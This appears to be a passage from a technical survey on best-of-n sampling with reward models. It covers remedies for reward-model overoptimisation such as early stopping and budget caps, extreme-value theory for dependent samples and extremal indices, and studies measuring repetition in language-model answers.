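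The table of failing reward models shows why. All six rank programs at best barely better than chance, so their defects extend well below the top scores. Ranking accuracy would miss a defect confined to the top 1%. But a pool of 32 answers also gives little information about the top 1%, and the tail measure averages over the top eighth. The experiment therefore couldn't test the case where the two measures should disagree most.

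The spread of the highest scores, which uses no labels, did no better than guessing.

### Remedies and the information they need

The early-stopping rule by Yano and colleagues is one of several methods meant to stop selection before it does harm. It uses only the scores for the current prompt. After each new answer, it fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the group with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other group has the larger standard deviation, the rule estimates the crossover n* and stops once it has drawn that many samples. It never stops before 32 samples.

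Treating the higher-scoring group as correct is a guess, but usually a reasonable one, because incorrect answers have the higher mean score in only 11% of problems. In 1.4% of all problems, incorrect answers have the higher mean and correct answers have the larger standard deviation, so stopping would prevent a later recovery. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 would reduce this share to 0.4%. But these figures come from labelled answers, while the rule has to estimate five parameters from perhaps 32 unlabelled scores. The two groups it finds may differ in length or style instead of correctness.

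For a maximum of 8,192 samples, the results were:

| Reward model | Change in accuracy, all problems | Accuracy on hacked problems without stopping | With stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | −0.02 points | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | +0.05 points | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | −0.08 points | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute for AI, 8B | +0.69 points | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

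The rule saves a quarter of the computation with almost no loss of accuracy, but it is a weak protection against reward hacking. On the hacked problems, it recovers only 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost after n = 32, probably in part because n* tends to be well above the best n. Stopping every problem at 32 would avoid the loss on hacked problems but give up the larger gains elsewhere.

The budget cap by Gui and colleagues needs correctness labels for a sample of answers. If the tail excess in that sample is negative, they set n to the value up to 32 that gave the highest accuracy in the sample. Otherwise they leave n at 32. On prompts not used for the choice, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.0085 over all 65 combinations, and by 0.092 in the six with a negative tail. Those six account for essentially all of the overall gain, since 6 × 0.092 / 65 ≈ 0.0085.

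In four of those six combinations, the best n was 1, so applying the cap meant ignoring the reward model and returning a random answer. That is sound, but in these cases the cap is more useful for finding bad reward models than for getting value from them.

Gui and colleagues compared the cap with a softer rule, which chooses at random among all 32 answers but favours those with high ranks. They used the labelled sample to set how strongly the rule favours them. The softer rule gained 0.0068 overall and 0.092 in the six failing combinations, about the same as the cap.

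HedgeTune, which Khalaf and colleagues proposed in 2025, also needs true rewards for a sample of answers. It converts scores to quantiles and looks for the strength of selection at which a small increase neither helps nor hurts. For best-of-n, treating n as a continuous quantity, this means solving

∫ Q(u)·u^(n−1)·(1 + n·log u) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The left side is the derivative of V(n). If Q has a single peak below the top quantile and V(n) rises at first, the solution is the best n. If the curve has several turning points, the equation could have several solutions, including a minimum. Gui and colleagues did not run HedgeTune on their pools. Their softer rule uses the same conversion to quantiles, but it picks the best setting by direct comparison instead of solving an equation.

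Best-of-Tails, by Hsu and colleagues, uses only the estimated tail of each prompt's scores, so it needs no correctness labels. Gui and colleagues could not include it in their comparison because it requires scores on a scale with a known upper limit, which the PPE data lack. Their result for the spread of the highest scores is a reason for caution about any method that uses only scores, but it does not test Best-of-Tails, which measures a different feature of the tail.

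## When the samples are not independent

The earlier results about the maximum use the formula F(x)^n, which requires independent draws. Draws are dependent if seeing one changes the odds for the next, even for someone who already knows the distribution they come from. Answers to the same prompt can be independent even though they often look very alike, because similarity is a property of that distribution. For example, tosses of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time are independent, even though most of them give the same result.

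### Similar answers and dependent answers

Separate calls with the same prompt and settings produce i.i.d. samples, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines best-of-n sampling using such samples. The samples are not independent if a fixed random seed makes every call return the same answer. The maximum of n scores then equals the first score for any n.

Independent samples can contain exact repeats. *PLDiv* (2026), which proposes a measure of diversity, counts repeats in sets of ten generated responses. In a story-completion task, 118 of 203 sets (58%) contain at least one exact repeat. Ten independent draws from 55 equally likely stories would contain a repeat just as often, as in the birthday problem.

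F(x)^n already accounts for repeated answers, so n should be the number of draws, not the number of distinct answers. If one answer has a probability of 90% and the other 10% is spread over a vast number of better ones, a hundred draws contain only about 11 different answers. The chance that none of the draws is in the top 1% is 0.99^100, or 37%. Using 11 in place of 100 would wrongly give 90%.

Pooling answers over prompts of varying difficulty creates a correlation: two attempts at a randomly chosen problem tend to succeed or fail together, even if the attempts at each problem are independent. Suppose a model solves half of the problems with probability 0.9 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.1. Its average success rate is 0.5, and ten independent attempts with that success rate would include a correct one 99.9% of the time. The true figure is 83%, because ten attempts at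 a hard problem often all fail.

Some methods do produce dependent answers to a single prompt:

- Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends them token by token and retains the most probable ones. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, cite findings that its output is often repetitive and lacks diversity.
- Branching methods generate several endings for the same opening, so a mistake in the opening affects all of them.
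- Sequential revision asks the model to improve its previous answer.
- Markov-chain methods, such as Faria and Smith's QAlign, build each new answer by changing part of the current one.

These methods may also change the distribution of each individual answer. A third revision may be better on average than a first attempt, in which case the scores are not identically distributed. The usual version of beam search returns the same answers every time, so there may be no randomness to describe. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*, point out that beam search's outputs are not draws from any well-defined distribution. A comparison with n fresh draws therefore has to consider both the dependence and the change in F.

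### A component that all the scores share

The simplest model of dependence gives every score a common part:

S_i = √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·e_i,

where Z and e_1, …, e_n are independent standard normal variables. Each score is then standard normal, and any two scores have correlation ρ. Because Z adds the same amount to every score,

M_n = √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·max(e_1, …, e_n).

Z has mean zero, so the expected maximum is √(1−ρ)·m_n, where m_n is again the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. To leading order, this is √(1−ρ)·√(2 log n).

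For ρ = 0.5 and n = 100, the expected maximum is 0.707 × 2.51 = 1.77, about the same as for 16 independent draws. But the standard deviation of the maximum is 0.77, compared with 0.54 for 16 independent draws and 0.43 for 100.

The limit law also changes, from Gumbel to normal. As n grows, the Gumbel variation in the largest e_i becomes negligible, while √ρ·Z keeps its standard deviation of √ρ. The maximum minus √(1−ρ)·m_n therefore converges to √ρ·Z, which is normal. At n = 100, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough for the shared part to contribute as much variance as the largest individual part.

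To leading order, k independent draws have the same expected maximum as these n correlated ones when √(2 log k) = √(1−ρ)·√(2 log n), so k is about n^(1−ρ). A different and better-known count comes from the variance of an average. The average of the n scores has variance

ρ + (1−ρ)/n = [1 + (n−1)ρ]/n,

the same as an average of n/[1 + (n−1)ρ] independent scores. This second count can never exceed 1/ρ. For ρ = 0.5, the two behave very differently:

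| n | Expected maximum | Independent draws with the same expected maximum | n^(1−ρ) | n/[1 + (n−1)ρ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 16 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 56 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 190 | 100 | 2.0 |

Averaging more scores can't remove the shared term Z, so the precision of the mean levels off at that of two independent draws. The maximum keeps rising because each new answer has another chance of a large e_i. For the maximum, the estimate n^(1−ρ) of the equivalent number of independent draws has the right exponent but is too low in practice, by a factor that grows very slowly with n.

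Whether a correlation of 0.5 lowers the achievable maximum depends on where Z comes from. If Z is the difference between easy and hard prompts, as in the earlier example of pooled scores, independent sampling on one prompt already achieves 1.77, and 2.51 could not have been reached. If Z is the quality of an opening that all 100 answers share, the correlation lowers the expected maximum from 2.51 to 1.77, and sampling a new opening for each answer would recover the difference.

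Using a few different openings recovers most of the expected maximum lost when all the answers share one opening. Suppose that a system generates ten openings and ten endings for each, and that half of the variance in scores comes from the opening. The expected maximum of the 100 scores is about 2.36 standard deviations above the mean, the same as for 67 independent draws. The variance formula, applied to the average correlation of 0.045 between two answers, gives the equivalent of only 18 independent draws.

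Other kinds of dependence can impose a ceiling on the maximum itself. Herrmann, Hofert and Nešlehová (2024), in *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence*, describe a sequence in which the maximum of n scores has exactly the distribution of the maximum of

1 + (1−c) + (1−c)² + … + (1−c)^(n−1)

independent scores, where c is between 0 and 1. (The count need not be a whole number, since it is just the power to which F is raised.) The sum never exceeds 1/c. With c = 0.1, a million draws are worth no more than ten independent ones. Correlation alone therefore does not determine how much extra samples add to the maximum.

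### Correlations that fade

In a chain of revisions, neighbouring answers are more alike than distant ones. The classical theory models such a chain as a stationary sequence, whose statistical behaviour is the same at every point. Let K(h) be the correlation between two standard normal scores that are h steps apart.

Let K(h) be the correlation between scores h steps apart. Berman proved in 1964 that if K(h)·log h tends to zero as h grows, the maximum of stationary Gaussian scores has the same Gumbel limit and constants as for independent scores. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (2018) notes that a standard textbook calls this condition "very weak". A chain in which each step preserves 90% of the previous score's deviation from the mean has K(h) = 0.9^h, which easily meets the condition.

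Mittal and Ylvisaker studied slower fading in 1975. If K(h)·log h tends to a positive number γ, the limit is a mixture of the two kinds of variation, which *Extremal independence in discrete random systems* (2021) describes as a convolution of a Gumbel and a normal distribution. In the usual units it is the distribution of

G − γ + √(2γ)·Z,

where G is a Gumbel variable and Z an independent standard normal one.

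The shared-component model explains the two extra terms. When ρ = γ/log n, the shared part has standard deviation √(γ/log n), which is √(2γ) times the Gumbel scale 1/√(2 log n). The factor √(1−ρ) lowers the maximum by about ρ·√(2 log n)/2, which is γ times the Gumbel scale.

If the correlation fades still more slowly, the limit is normal. Mittal and Ylvisaker proved this when K(h) falls monotonically to zero and K(h)·log h rises monotonically to infinity. The maximum is centred at √(1−K(n)) times its centre for independent samples, then scaled by √K(n). Some regularity is needed, because the limit may not be normal if we assume only that K(h)·log h goes to infinity. Li and Muirhead (2026), in *The maximum of a strongly correlated Gaussian process*, replace the two monotonicity conditions with a weaker one, which limits how much K may vary over a wide range of distances.

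The proof uses the fact that the best linear approximation of the maximum is a sum of all the scores, each weighted by its probability of being the highest. In the shared-component model, every score is equally likely to be the highest, so this approximation is the plain average. For large n, the average is almost exactly √ρ·Z, which accounts for nearly all the variation in the maximum.

The maximum of correlated scores can have a normal limit and still be nearly as large as the maximum of independent scores. *Random-walk in Beta-distributed random environment* (2015) gives an example in which all pairs have the same correlation, which shrinks slowly as the number of draws n grows. The maximum divided by √(2 log n) still tends to 1, as it does for independent scores.

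### Clusters of high scores

When high scores cluster, several of them may give only one independent chance of a high maximum. The extremal index, which Leadbetter made precise in 1983, measures this effect.

Choose a level u_n that τ of the n scores exceed on average. For independent scores, the probability that none exceeds it tends to e^(−τ). If for a dependent sequence it tends to e^(−θτ), with the same θ for every τ, then θ is the extremal index. It lies between 0 and 1, and for high levels

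P(M_n ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(θn).

The maximum therefore behaves like that of θn independent scores. According to *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021), θ exists, apart from technicalities, if the sequence is stationary, distant stretches of it are nearly independent, and it does not stay above a high level for long. Under such conditions, 1/θ is the average number of high scores in a cluster. *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) notes that this interpretation can fail in special cases. For whole-number scores, which may have no suitable levels u_n, *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) defines θ directly by comparing P(M_n ≤ u_n) with F(u_n)^(θn).

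Buriticá and colleagues illustrate the extremal index θ with a sequence in which each value is the largest of three consecutive independent draws. An exceptionally high draw appears three times in a row, so θ = 1/3.

The extremal index changes the location of a Gumbel limit but not its shape. Raising exp(−e^(−x)) to the power θ gives exp(−θ·e^(−x)), the same curve moved left by log(1/θ). In units of the scores, the loss is

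a_n·log(1/θ).

Suppose a system draws 25 independent answers and lists each four times, so θ = 0.25 and n = 100. For standard normal scores a_n is 0.33, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.33 × 1.39, or about 0.46 standard deviations. The exact loss is 0.54, from 2.51 for 100 independent draws to 1.97 for 25, which is small given that three quarters of the answers are duplicates. The formula underestimates the loss partly because it uses the scale at n = 100 throughout, and the scale is larger at smaller n.

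The tail of the scores affects clustering as much as the correlation does. In a chain where each value is φ times the previous one plus fresh noise, θ = 1 if the noise is normal, according to Buriticá and colleagues. If the noise follows Student's t-distribution with α degrees of freedom, the extremal index of the absolute values is 1 − |φ|^α, which is 0.27 for φ = 0.9 and α = 3. With t-distributed noise, one very large shock keeps the chain high for several steps, whereas a normal chain usually falls back from a very high value before reaching another equally high one.

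An index of θ = 1 describes only the limit. In the normal chain with φ = 0.9, a score above the 99th percentile has a 54% chance of being followed by another, and at the one-in-a-million level the chance is still about 25%. A few hundred revisions of this kind are therefore equivalent to noticeably fewer independent draws.

At the other extreme, the shared-component model with any fixed ρ > 0 has θ = 0. An extremal index of zero means that the equivalent number of independent draws, here n^(1−ρ), becomes a vanishing fraction of n. The maximum still grows without limit, so drawing more samples still helps.

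### Errors shared by a prompt or a family

The distinction between shared and individual variation also applies to the reward model's errors. Write the error of answer i as

ε_i = A + B_f + C_i.

All answers to the prompt share A, answers in a family f of similar answers share B_f, and C_i is specific to one answer. For example, a reward model might overrate every answer to a medical question (A), overrate answers that use bullet points (B_f), and misjudge one answer because of an odd phrase (C_i).

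A doesn't change which answer is selected, because it raises or lowers all the scores together. A large value of A makes the gap large on one prompt, but if A averages zero over prompts, it adds nothing to the average gap. Selection can increase the average gap by favoring answers from an overrated family (through B_f) or individual answers that are overrated (through C_i).

Suppose that 100 answers fall into ten families of ten, that their true rewards are independent standard normal variables, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to quality. The results depend on which part contains the error:

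| Part that contains the error | Expected score | Expected true reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt (A) | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| Family (B) | about 3.3 | about 2.0 | about 1.3 |
| Individual answer (C) | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The same amount of error can thus do no harm or lower quality by 0.74 standard deviations. Neither a reward model's overall error variance nor the correlation between pooled scores and pooled true rewards distinguishes these cases.

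If the number of families stays at ten while n grows, the gap from family errors levels off at 1.54, the expected maximum of ten standard normal variables. At that point the best answers in all the families are almost equally good, so the winner comes from the most overrated family. The winner's true reward still rises with n because selection within a family is free of error. If extra samples keep reaching new families, the gap keeps growing too.

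Very large errors are also less damaging when a family shares them. Selection then picks a family roughly at random, but it still returns the best of the ten answers in that family, with an expected true reward of 1.54. Equally large individual errors would reduce the expected true reward to zero, the average. If instead all ten answers in a family have the same quality as well as the same error, the 100 answers offer only ten choices. The expected true reward is then 1.09, and the gap is also 1.09.

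This is consistent with independent sampling. For a fixed prompt and reward model, A and each B_f are constants. If every call picks a family at random and then an answer from it, the scores are i.i.d. draws from a mixture, and their maximum has distribution function F(x)^n. We treat A and each B_f as random only when we average over prompts, as in the table.

Correlation between judges' errors is a separate problem from correlation between samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine language models acted as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about two independent votes. The formula n/[1 + (n−1)ρ], with n as the number of judges, applies here because the votes are averaged. But averaging doesn't remove the error the judges share, and best-of-n can select for that error if it varies between answers.

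### Measured correlations in repeated sampling

Bay and Yearick released their own study in June 2026. It reanalyses two public collections of answers to mathematics problems, both from 2024. In the first, Llama-3 models attempted each problem 10,000 times. For each model and benchmark, Bay and Yearick estimated the correlation between the correctness of two attempts at the same problem, pooled over problems:

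| Benchmark | Model | Average accuracy | Correlation ρ | 95% interval | 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 77% | 0.47 | 0.40 to 0.54 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B | 93% | 0.41 | 0.24 to 0.54 | 2.5 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B | 27% | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.55 | 2.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B | 48% | 0.61 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 1.6 |

These correlations come from differences in difficulty between problems, since the attempts at each problem were independent. Bay and Yearick conclude that 10,000 attempts at one problem give about as much information as two independent ones. This is correct for estimating average accuracy on a benchmark, because more attempts at one problem give no information about how hard the others are. It is wrong for estimating accuracy on that one problem, where each attempt is an independent sample, and it does not apply to the highest score for that problem.

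The second collection can separate the two sources of correlation. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 500 competition problems 256 times each, in each of five sessions. If attempts within a session depended on each other, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions more than expected by chance. The excess variation was equivalent to a correlation of only 0.0007 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0009). The correlation pooled over problems was about 0.40, so nearly all of it came from differences in difficulty between problems.

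A correlation of 0.0007 slightly affects an average, since the variance formula reduces 256 attempts to an effective number of 217. For the maximum of normal scores with the same correlation, the effective number would be 256^(1−0.0007), or about 255. The measurement also suggests that few answers form dependent clusters, because if every attempt came with one identical copy, the average correlation would be about 0.004, several times the upper end of the interval. But the measurement is of correctness, so it doesn't directly test whether high reward-model scores cluster.

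Bay and Yearick nevertheless call the second collection a "dependent-draw log", because the answers are repetitive. The median effective number of final answers per problem was about 13 in 256 attempts. They define this number as 1/Σp², where p is the share of attempts that give a particular answer and the sum is over all distinct answers. It measures how concentrated the answers are, although the paper describes it as a count of distinct answers. If 69 of the 256 attempts gave the same answer and the other 187 all gave different ones, there would be 188 distinct answers but an effective number of only about 13.

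Best-of-256 still chooses among 256 independent scores, not 13. A reward model usually scores the whole solution, so two solutions that reach the same final answer can have different scores.

The concentration of answers matters more for majority voting, which returns the most common answer. On this collection, at least one of 256 attempts was correct for 88% of problems, but voting levelled off at 45%, because on the other problems the most common answer was wrong. More attempts can't change which answer the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling and the limit 1/ρ the correlation ceiling:

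| Use of the samples | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Estimating average accuracy on a benchmark | the correlation ceiling, 1/ρ |
| Majority voting | the modal ceiling |
| Best-of-n with a reward model | how well the reward model ranks the answers |
| Finding any correct answer with a perfect checker | whether the model can produce one |

In some passages the paper also applies the modal ceiling to best-of-n, but that holds only if the reward model gives higher scores to common answers. With a good reward model, best-of-n can select a correct answer that appears once in 256 attempts, and with a bad one it can select an equally rare wrong answer. Neither ceiling therefore limits the highest of n scores on a single prompt.

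### Spreading the samples out

Dependence can also help, if it makes the samples differ more than independent ones would. The method of Li and colleagues assigns each possible answer an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is the answer's probability, so a uniformly random point selects each answer with the right probability. One version of the method places n points at equal distances and shifts them all by the same random amount. Each point is still uniform on its own, so each sampled answer has the same distribution as in ordinary sampling, but no two points can be close together.

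Li and colleagues tested this on arithmetic puzzles, mazes, Sudoku and small pattern puzzles, with models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. To reach a given probability that at least one answer was correct, their method needed 25% to 47% fewer samples than independent draws. They also prove that if each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n is correct can't exceed np, however the samples depend on each other. At p = 1/n this limit is 100%, and independent draws achieve about 63%.

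By the same argument, the expected maximum of n samples can't exceed the average of the top 1/n of the score distribution. It reaches this limit when exactly one sample always falls in that top slice. For 100 standard normal scores, the limit is 2.67, compared with 2.51 for independent draws, and it would take nearly 160 independent draws to reach 2.67. For exponential scores, the limit is log n + 1, compared with about log n + 0.577 for independent draws, so matching it independently takes about e^0.423 ≈ 1.53 times as many samples.

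For such scores, spreading the samples out therefore helps at most as much as drawing about 50% more samples, as long as each answer keeps its original distribution. Getting the full gain would require ordering the possible answers by score in advance. Li and colleagues order them by their tokens, and their experiments measure correctness, so the gain for reward-model scores is unknown.

The previous section's formula for estimating results at smaller n also fails for dependent samples, because it assumes a pool of independent draws. Four answers picked at random from a spread-out batch of eight are generally not spread out the way a batch of four would be. Li and colleagues instead take every second point, because those points are still evenly spaced with a random shift. Beam search has the same problem but no such simple solution, because a search with 4 beams may return answers that a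 search with 32 beams does not.

### Measurements of repetition

Several studies measure how similar a model's answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each gave 50 responses to open-ended prompts. The paper reports that responses to a request for a metaphor about time formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Responses from different models also overlapped closely, with the 50 most similar responses to a prompt coming from about eight models on average.

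*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes part of this. It finds one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, instead of two clusters. It also questions the similarity threshold of 0.8. Among response pairs that express different ideas about the same prompt, 20% to 32% exceed that threshold, so much of the measured similarity may come from answering the same question.

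Rare answers matter most for best-of-n. If the reward model scores some of them highly, the maximum depends on how often they appear, which average similarity measures poorly. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. It sends each model the same open-ended request 1,000 times, merges responses with nearly the same meaning, and estimates how many kinds of answer have not appeared yet. Most models had produced only about 23% of their estimated kinds of answer, so new ones would keep appearing after 1,000 draws. The estimate depends on how similar two responses must be to count as the same.

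All of these measures describe the distribution of answers, and independent draws could produce any of their results. A test for dependence would compare answers from the same batch with answers from separate batches for the same prompt. If pairs within a batch are no more alike than pairs from different batches, there is no sign of dependence, however repetitive the answers are. Bay and Yearick ran this kind of test on correctness when they compared five sessions.

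None of these studies estimates an extremal index for reward-model scores, and there appears to be no published estimate elsewhere. For fresh independent calls with continuous scores, the index θ is 1, so no estimate is needed. Estimates are needed for revision and Markov-chain sampling, where a calculation that assumes n independent scores may overstate the expected maximum. One could divide a long chain into blocks and count how many contain a score above a high threshold. If 50 high scores fall into 20 blocks, the average cluster has 2.5 high scores, and θ is about 0.4. The estimate would need repeating at several thresholds and block lengths, since clusters that look large at the 95th percentile may be smaller at higher thresholds.
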